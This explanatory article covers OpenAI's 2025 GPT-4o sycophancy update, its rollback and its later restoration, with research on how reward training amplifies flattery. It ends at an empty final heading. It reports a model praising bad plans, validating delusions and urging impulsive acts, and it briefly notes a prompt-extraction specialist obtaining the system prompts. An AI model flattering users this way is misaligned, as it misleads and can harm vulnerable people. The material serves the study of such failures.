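# Reverting deployed language models in 2025: the GPT-4o rollback in April and its return in August

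## How a chatbot's model is updated, rolled back and retired

In 2025 OpenAI twice replaced the language model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and then brought back the earlier one. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that made the model flatter users. On 28 April it began moving users back to the previous version. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, and within a week it offered GPT-4o to paying customers again because users had protested.

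Researchers call the April fault sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. Suppose a man with two months of savings tells the chatbot that he will quit his job on Friday to sell hand-painted doorstops, and asks for its opinion. A sycophantic chatbot would praise his courage and urge him to ignore the doubters, while a better one would ask how many doorstops he has sold and how he will pay the rent when his savings run out.

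Agreeing with a user is often right, but OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, offers a test for when it becomes a fault, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes. On a factual question, the facts in the answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance merely to match the user's. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of the April episode, describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared that account to a good postmortem, the report an engineering team writes after an outage, but written about a personality bug.

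### Weights, post-training and the system prompt

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which differ between versions of the model. Training sets the weights in two broad stages. The first builds a base model from a huge quantity of text, and the second, called post-training, shapes how it answers and behaves.

OpenAI describes its post-training as two steps. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things, and OpenAI decides how much each one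 counts. A shift in that balance can change the model's manner in every conversation at once, and this was part of what went wrong with the April update. The weights contain no separate setting for flattery that an engineer could turn down. Georgetown Law makes this point about sycophancy in general, attributing it to the combination of training data, learning, context and the framing of the prompt.

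Developers usually update a chat model with a new round of post-training. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through offline evaluations on prepared sets of questions, hands-on trials by staff, and safety checks. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

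A chatbot's behavior depends on its system prompt as well as its weights. The model receives this set of instructions before each conversation, and OpenAI can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such edits. One, on 12 May 2025, aimed to make GPT-4o use its image-generation tool when a user wanted an image. Another, on 22 January 2026, made a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the April update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. A fault in a chatbot's behavior may therefore come from its weights, its instructions or both, and a user cannot tell which.

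### One name, many versions

The name "GPT-4o" covered a series of models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by its own count, had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by 2 May 2025. The release notes for the same period list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, dated from 12 August 2024 to 25 April 2025. OpenAI did not explain the difference. It may have considered one update too small to count, or left out the one it had just withdrawn.

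Some of the changes were easy to see. The January 2025 version used emoji more freely, and the March 2025 version used fewer. Others were hard to describe, even for OpenAI. In August 2024 the company told users that they tended to prefer the new version, but that measuring and explaining exactly how its answers differed was still a research problem.

ChatGPT's users had no say in how its models were updated, rolled back or retired. Paying customers could pick a model by name from a menu, but OpenAI decided which weights that name referred to. In its first statement on the April episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

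Software developers have more control. They use the API, a paid interface that lets their own programs send requests to the models, and can ask for a snapshot, which is a version with a fixed date in its name. OpenAI says snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior stays consistent. It lists three for GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A developer who requests "gpt-4o" without a date is using an alias, a name that OpenAI can point to any snapshot.

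A separate alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", followed the version ChatGPT was running. OpenAI offered it for trying out the newest chat improvements and recommended its ordinary API models for most other work. The name GPT-4o could therefore refer to different models in ChatGPT and the API on the same day. According to a 2025 reply in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, ChatGPT's model had changed that week while "gpt-4o" in the API still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply included a promise of a dated 2025 snapshot within weeks, but OpenAI's list of GPT-4o snapshots contains none. Developers therefore had only the moving alias for the versions ChatGPT used in 2025, and OpenAI removed it from the API on 17 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

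In January 2026 OpenAI pointed several audio aliases at newer snapshots and named the older ones in its *Changelog* in case developers needed them. A developer unhappy with the change could undo it by editing one line of code, whereas only OpenAI can undo a model change in ChatGPT.

### Three ways back

The fastest remedy for a misbehaving model is a new system prompt. OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025, while it was still preparing the larger repair, and said the change was meant to mitigate much of the harm. A prompt can probably do no more than that, because it counteracts the effects of training without removing them from the weights.

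In a rollback, the developer replaces the faulty version of a model with the one it used before. This requires no new training, only the earlier weights and the machines to run them. The April rollback still took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. A rollback also removes any improvements the newer weights introduced. OpenAI's release notes of 25 April had advertised better judgment about when to save memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and any of those gains that came from the new training would be lost.

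The older version also has faults. Georgetown Law argues that sycophancy was a problem across the industry before the April update and remained so after OpenAI withdrew it. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on a bad answer. In the same brief, Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told users after the rollback that the replies they had been reading could have fed their anger or doubts.

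Restoring a model differs from rolling one back, though people sometimes call both a "rollback." A company restores a model when it offers it again after withdrawing it in favor of a successor. This reverses a product decision, and the successor need not be faulty or be withdrawn. In August 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and brought GPT-4o back alongside it for paying users. GPT-4o had stayed available in the API throughout, as Willison noted at the time, so OpenAI did not have to retrieve it from an archive.

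Restoring an old model lets people choose it again, but its weaknesses return too. The company may still remove it later. When the name covers several versions, people can't tell from "GPT-4o is back" which version has returned.

The planned withdrawal of a model is called retirement. OpenAI has used the related word "deprecated" in two senses. In the API, a model is deprecated once OpenAI has announced its retirement, and developers can go on using it until the shutdown date. But when OpenAI (2026) wrote of August 2025 that it had "first deprecated" GPT-4o and "later restored access", it meant that it had already removed the model from ChatGPT.

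OpenAI also gives API customers and ChatGPT users different amounts of notice. API customers are supposed to get at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. OpenAI gave less notice than that for the last two GPT-4o snapshots, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice, from 29 January to 13 February 2026, before GPT-4o left the app for the second time. Shutdown does not necessarily mean that the weights are gone, since OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

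### From first exposure to full reversal

Willison's comparison with an outage breaks down on timing. When a server fails, requests fail with it and alarms go off. A model that flatters its users goes on answering every request, and the users may rate the answers highly. How long such a fault lasts depends on six moments:

1. First exposure: the first users receive answers from the faulty version.
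2. First evidence: a tester, a user or a monitoring tool picks up a sign of the fault.
3. Recognition: the developer concludes that the signs add up to a fault in the model.
4. Decision: the developer chooses a remedy.
5. First mitigation: a partial repair, often a new system prompt, reaches users.
6. Last user moved: nobody receives answers from the faulty version any more.

Detection lag is the time from when users are first exposed to a problem until the developer recognizes it. The time from then until the last user has moved to another version measures how fast the developer can act.

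The moments in this list are hard to date. First exposure usually comes before the official launch, because an A/B test already gives the new version to some users. OpenAI ran such a test on the April update and has not published when it began, so any lag counted from 24 April is a minimum. Evidence of a problem can come even earlier. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Repair may not have a single date either, since a developer may move its users in groups. On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones (reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). Outsiders can often date exposure and repair from public statements like this one, but to date recognition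 and decision they depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to publish.

How quickly a developer corrects a fault seems to depend largely on whether it monitors a metric that the fault affects. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. On 10 January 2026, while shortening the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question in its faster modes, OpenAI also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake. It corrected the setting 25 days later, on 4 February, but did not publish the date it noticed the mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

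## How the April 2025 update learned to flatter, and why the checks passed it

OpenAI built the April update by combining several changes to GPT-4o's post-training, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. The combined model flattered people. It went through four kinds of release check, and OpenAI reports a complaint only from the staff who did the hands-on trials. The company released the model anyway because the people in its A/B test had liked it.

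### What OpenAI changed in training

The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal responses. The second is reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI keeps trying new reward signals, and it concedes that each one "has its quirks." Because the signals are weighted relative to one another, adding one reduces the influence of the others, even if nobody intends it.

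The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement said it already used such ratings in training, so the new element may have been the signal's form or its weight. The ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records only how one person felt about one answer soon after reading it. Someone may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, but nobody asks them to rate that answer again after they have tried the plan. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

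The update also changed how the model used memory, the facts that ChatGPT keeps about a person from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later work makes a broader effect plausible. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-4o. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. However, the users were synthetic, and the experiment measured the effect of a profile on finished models, whereas OpenAI had changed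 the training.

The third ingredient OpenAI named was fresher data. It did not explain how newer data could have made the model more flattering.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not disclose what that signal measures or how much influence it lost, and it called the explanation an early assessment.

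### How changes that pass alone can fail together

This example uses invented numbers. The model writes two answers to the man with the doorstops, a candid one with questions about his sales and rent, and a flattering one with praise for his courage. On the primary signal, which here stands for accuracy and good judgment, the candid answer scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. On the user-feedback signal, which estimates how much people will like an answer, the candid answer scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.85.

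Let w be the weight on the primary signal and 1 − w the weight on user feedback. The total scores are:

- candid: 0.80w + 0.55(1 − w) = 0.55 + 0.25w
- flattering: 0.60w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.25w

The two totals are equal when 0.50w = 0.30, which gives w = 0.6. Training favors the candid answer when w is above 0.6 and the flattering one when it is below.

Suppose now that w starts at 0.72, and that engineers are considering three changes, each of which would lower it by 0.06.

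| Changes adopted | Weight on primary signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.730 | 0.670 |
| Any one | 0.66 | 0.715 | 0.685 |
| Any two | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| All three | 0.54 | 0.685 | 0.715 |

Engineers who test each change separately see the candid answer win every time, but when they adopt all three, the flattering answer wins. OpenAI's actual changes may not have added up this neatly, and they may have acted on more than one weight. The example shows only that separate approvals are weak evidence about a combination when a threshold is close.

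A lead of 0.03 looks too small to matter, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the arithmetic for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. They assume idealized training that raises the reward as far as it can while paying a price for moving away from the starting model. With two possible answers, their result comes down to one line:

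new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × (flattering score − candid score))

Here β is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the starting model flatters in 30 percent of its answers and β is 50, both again invented numbers. With the weight at 0.72, training cuts flattery to about 2 percent of answers. With one change the figure is 9 percent, with two it is 30 percent, and with all three it is 66 percent. Even one change more than quadruples the flattery, but the engineers would notice only if they were counting it.

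Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a model more sycophantic when agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training the averages can mislead, because a few agreeing answers with extreme scores may outweigh all the rest. The shift is also largest where the starting model gives a mix of both kinds of answer, and close to zero where it almost always gives the same kind. That may be why training makes a model's advice more sycophantic than its arithmetic, since a request for advice has many more reasonable answers than a sum does.

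They also looked for this bias in reward models that anyone can download. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they then had a reward model pick the best of many answers, giving it more answers to choose from made the results more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. OpenAI's reward signals are private, so outsiders cannot run the same test on the April update.

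### Where in training sycophancy arises

Years before the April update, researchers suspected that human ratings teach models to flatter. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. But Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large models agreed with a user's stated opinions before any training on human feedback, and that such training neither increased nor removed this tendency.

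Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these researchers had measured two different behaviors. Yao's team tested 13 checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at successive stages of training) from five lines of open models. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. In another test, the team waited for the model's answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

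A wrong claim placed before the question swayed every base model. The base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and post-training mostly preserved that ranking. After an objection, the base models largely kept their answers, but the finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held with little confidence. The tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

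These were small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, answering exam questions with a single letter, which is quite different from a chatbot praising a bad business plan. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that kind of flattery. It used three tests to compare three open models at different stages of training. One test scores whether replies to people asking for personal advice validate them, avoid direct guidance or accept their framing without question. The base models scored between 41 and 53 percent on this test, and between 74 and 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then moved the scores by at most 4 points. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four.

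Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to volume. Fine-tuning showed the models between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training did, and the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy were all fine-tuning sets. But frontier models wrote many of those examples after their own preference training, so people's ratings may have shaped the fine-tuning data indirectly, as the researchers point out. The same could happen at OpenAI, whose ideal responses come partly from existing models.

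These results don't rule out the thumbs-up data as a cause of the April problem. They concern where in training a model first becomes sycophantic, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably worse than the previous one. A model can acquire much of its sycophancy early and still get worse when a developer changes the reward.

Whose ratings a developer uses also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three public collections of human preferences. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a set built by paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and 1.5 points in a set from annotators in five countries. The gap was often widest where agreement was deserved. But on moral or personal claims that the researchers had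 judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's users favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in five countries favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like the Arena votes, come from the chatbot's users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will like an answer that confirms it. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is about the riskiest kind of rating a developer could train on.

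Replacing the raters with a machine does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. When the researchers trained a small model on each set of rules, undeserved agreement averaged 39.9 percent, compared with 36.9 percent when the rules rewarded the opposite quality. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. OpenAI designs ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, and acknowledged after April that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

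### The release checks

OpenAI uses offline evaluations to estimate how useful a model will be. These are prepared sets of questions that cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on behavior. But none of the evaluations was designed to detect sycophancy, and a model can improve at coding while becoming more flattering.

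Single-question tests are also a poor way to find this fault. Yao and colleagues gave post-trained models wrong suggestions on questions the models could otherwise answer. The models adopted the suggestion on 12 to 52 percent of these questions when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to their own answer.

A better test would not have been hard to build. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) built one from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and gave them to 11 models in public use. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases. The paper came out after the April episode, but the forum's verdicts were already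 public.

**Expert spot checks.** Experienced model designers at OpenAI talk at length with each candidate model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks." They judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful and fit the Model Spec. In April the testers sensed a problem, but they had only an impression to report, and OpenAI had no rule that let an impression stop a release. OpenAI admitted that it reviewed general behavior less formally than the safety risks it tracked, and promised to let concerns about behavior block future launches.

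**Safety evaluations.** The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also examined answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress over time. For frontier models, it also checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people attack the model to find its weaknesses. None of these tests targeted the April fault, which needed no malicious user. The model encouraged bad ideas when ordinary people asked ordinary questions, and each sentence of such an answer could be harmless on its own.

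**A/B tests.** In these tests, OpenAI compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the product. The few users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI acknowledged that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The company had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to help decide whether the model was better. The test could confirm that the training had worked, but it gave little independent evidence that people were better off.

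A larger test would have made the flattering version's apparent advantage more convincing, because more ratings reduce the noise in a measurement without changing what it measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that users give a thumbs-up to 70 percent of the answers they rate from the old version and 72 percent from the flattering one. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is about 2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 100,000 ratings each, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the lead is beyond doubt.

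Cheng and colleagues give good reason to think that flattery raises such numbers. In one experiment, 804 people read a hypothetical quarrel and an AI's reply to it. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI or a more candid one. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the candid one.

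So the more harmful chatbot would have scored better in an A/B test that counts ratings and return visits. A longer test might have worked better than a larger one, if people tire of constant praise or notice its effects on them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single session, so their study can't show whether people do, and OpenAI has not published how long its own test ran.

### Two accounts of the launch decision

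OpenAI describes the decision to launch as a choice between good metrics and some testers' subjective doubts. It went with the metrics, and a week later called that "the wrong call." The company wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing." Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off.

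Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. By their account, engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

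By then, whether users came back each day had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues had asked why usage should matter at all. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to return to the chatbot that had misled them about their own quarrels.

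Choosing among several candidates makes this worse. Shapira and colleagues show that when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, traits common among high-reward answers become more common in the output. Their result is about single answers, but the same reasoning should apply to whole models. If OpenAI's candidates differed in how much they flattered users, and flattery brought users back, then picking the candidate with the best return rate favored the one that flattered most.

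Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then examined HH. A member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. The model praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong each conversation. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. "Performance metrics won out over vibes," Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, and OpenAI released HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes their report, says that the team warned against the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the team's complaint about HH but no recommendation to hold it back.

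The accounts conflict most plainly over whether anyone at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI's wording suggests that testers sensed a change but did not name it. The employees' account suggests that they had named it and were discussing it in a dedicated channel. Both could be literally true if the word appeared on Slack but never in the formal notes of the hands-on tests, since OpenAI's denial covers only those tests. The reporters do not date the channel, though their narrative places it before the release. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's post would think the company had less warning than its employees describe.

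The two accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI says its usual process puts hands-on testing before the A/B test, while the employees say Model Behavior checked HH after it had already won with users. If the employees are right, the testers were objecting to a version users already preferred, which is harder than raising a doubt about one candidate among many.

OpenAI's account and its employees' account mostly agree on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight in training HH to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says each of the changes in the update may have played a part, and gives the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an example. The employees' version is simpler, perhaps because staff had investigated further by then, or because they were recalling events from several months earlier.

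OpenAI has reason to present the failure as hard to foresee, and former or anonymous employees may have reasons to show that they saw it coming. But three people gave the reporters the same account of the Slack channel, and nothing in OpenAI's post rules it out, so the employees' version is more likely on this point. The channel's messages and the testers' notes would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published either.

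## Noticing and reversing the update, 24 to 29 April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Altman wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality," as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. In its release notes, OpenAI (2025) described "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, so users who found ChatGPT full of praise that evening had little reason to suspect a new model. A week later the company conceded that the notes had contained too little information, and said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be small.

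By Saturday, Altman had admitted that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI writes that it monitored early usage, user feedback and other internal signals for two days, and that by Sunday the model was clearly falling short of expectations. Both dates can be right if Altman at first thought the flattery was a longstanding tendency of the model rather than a reason to withdraw the update.

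Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on Sunday 27 April OpenAI decided to abandon the version its staff called HH and return to GG, a version from late March. That night Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying," and OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI started the rollback the same day, since restoring the old weights did not require knowing what was wrong with the new ones.

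By Tuesday all free users were back on the old version, and Altman posted that he hoped to finish restoring it for paying users later that day. OpenAI's first statement, published the same day, began "We have rolled back last week's GPT‑4o update." Neowin covered the post and the statement in one article, so some paying customers may have read that the update had been rolled back while they were still using it.

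| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins, Thu 24 April | OpenAI recognizes the fault, Sun 27 April | 3 days |
| Rollout ends, Fri 25 April | OpenAI recognizes the fault, Sun 27 April | 2 days |
| OpenAI recognizes the fault, Sun 27 April | New system prompt, late Sun 27 April | Less than 1 day |
| OpenAI recognizes the fault, Sun 27 April | Rollback begins, Mon 28 April | 1 day |
| Rollback begins, Mon 28 April | Rollback ends, Tue 29 April | About 24 hours |
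| Rollout begins, Thu 24 April | Rollback ends, Tue 29 April | 5 days |

OpenAI published only dates for most of these events, not hours, so a duration counted in whole days could be off by almost a day either way. Even so, OpenAI probably took longer to recognize the fault than to reverse the update.

### What alerted people

Many early complaints came from people who had deliberately tested the chatbot. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." In the best-known example, which Willison (2025) copied from Reddit, it called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius." The writer Josh Whiton asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English and received an estimate of 130 to 145, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). An account that often criticizes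 AI posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family over radio signals coming through the walls, and ChatGPT praised this person for "taking control of your own life."

These people could recognize the flattery because they already knew what a sensible answer would be, which someone sincerely asking whether to leave a partner does not. VentureBeat quotes a Reddit user who described a friend in that position. ChatGPT had confirmed the friend's every negative thought and recommended a breakup, and the user, rather than the friend, saw a problem.

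Flattery can also please people who are well placed to recognize it. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and reading that her material was "a game-changer." She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

The complaints spread quickly because prominent people repeated them, including Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. By Wednesday several journalists had contacted Willison about the story.

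*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined how people notice sycophancy without deliberately testing for it, using discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. Many people complain about flattery without knowing the word "sycophancy," so the researchers searched for 73 related terms taken from the research literature. They found 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025, written by 54,014 people. They read posts and comments to identify recurring themes, then estimated how common each theme was by counting characteristic words.

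The users had four main ways of detecting sycophancy:

- They noticed stock phrases of praise, often at the start of a reply.
- They tested ChatGPT on things they already understood, for example by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad.
- They compared its answer with another source, such as a rival chatbot, a book or an earlier version of ChatGPT.
- They asked the same question in different ways and watched whether the answer changed to suit them.

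Only the first of these takes no extra effort or knowledge, and it catches praise rather than bad advice. The April update was easy to catch partly because it praised users so extravagantly. A version that endorsed the same bad decisions in a sober tone might have stayed in use much longer.

By the researchers' counts, forum users expressed serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 percent of the discussion and favorable views of it in about 10 percent. Some of those who welcomed it were coping with trauma, isolation or mental illness, and said the validation helped them. A company that looked only at its users' average reaction might see nothing wrong.

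Noshin and colleagues collected posts that began two months after the rollback, and their search terms selected people already discussing the problem. Their data therefore can't show what share of ordinary users notices it. People who notice may also be wrong about the details. One participant recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May, which is close to the reverse of what happened. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) includes a complaint from 27 April that is actually about GPT-4.1, a separate OpenAI model.

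OpenAI has not said which internal signals persuaded it to reverse the update. Ratings and usage had looked good in the A/B test, so the public complaints probably counted for a lot that weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Apart from the screenshots people posted, OpenAI had no routine way to find users in distress.

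### The new system prompt

Changing the system prompt was the obvious thing to try on a Sunday night, because engineers can do it in one place and reach all users quickly without loading a different model onto any machine. They can also edit the prompt again within minutes if the new wording causes trouble.

OpenAI did not publish the text of the system prompt, but an outsider known as Pliny the Liberator, who specializes in tricking chatbots into revealing their instructions, obtained both versions. Willison (2025) compared them. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's preferences and try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

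OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about the user's vibe had not caused the sycophancy, and other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the weights. The line had looked like the cause, especially after McLaughlin blamed the launch's system message in his post on Monday and said OpenAI had "found an antidote." Willison at first chose to believe this too, but later added a correction. Months later, a participant in Noshin and colleagues' data still cited the old prompt as proof that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose.

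McLaughlin promised only that GPT-4o would be "slightly better" after the change. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that a prompt could undo a habit learned in training. One user complained on X that the updated model was ignoring custom instructions, the standing requests that users can write. If that was common, an instruction from OpenAI may also have had less effect than usual.

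Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious." He was describing a general risk, and nobody has shown that the new prompt had this effect. But most of the public evidence against the update consisted of obvious flattery. If the prompt had removed only the praise, the screenshots would have stopped, and people with a bad plan might still have received encouragement. OpenAI would then have faced little public pressure to fix the rest, so it matters that the company had already decided to replace the weights.

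### Switching the weights

A service as large as ChatGPT runs copies of a model on many machines. To go back to an older version, engineers have to load the older weights onto each machine, which can't answer users while it loads them. If they switched every machine at once, the whole service would stop.

Engineers normally avoid this by switching machines in batches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 machines run the faulty version and engineers switch 50 at a time, taking an hour to load the weights and check each batch. The work takes 20 hours, and the service keeps 95 percent of its capacity. Larger batches would shorten the job but leave less capacity for users and expose more of them to any unexpected error. OpenAI did not describe its procedure, but its concern for stability fits this trade-off.

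OpenAI also did not explain why it moved free users back to the earlier version first. They were probably most of the people using the faulty version, so moving them first would have cut exposure fastest. OpenAI may also have wanted to find any problems with the switch before they affected paying customers. While they waited, paying customers could choose another model from the menu, provided they knew that GPT-4o was the problem.

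OpenAI could not remove only the flattery, because the combined changes had produced a single set of weights and no part of it holds the effect of the thumbs-up signal by itself. To keep the other changes, engineers would have had to train a new version without the faulty signal and repeat the release checks. That takes far longer than a rollback, and users would have kept receiving the faulty version in the meantime.

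### What the rollback could not undo

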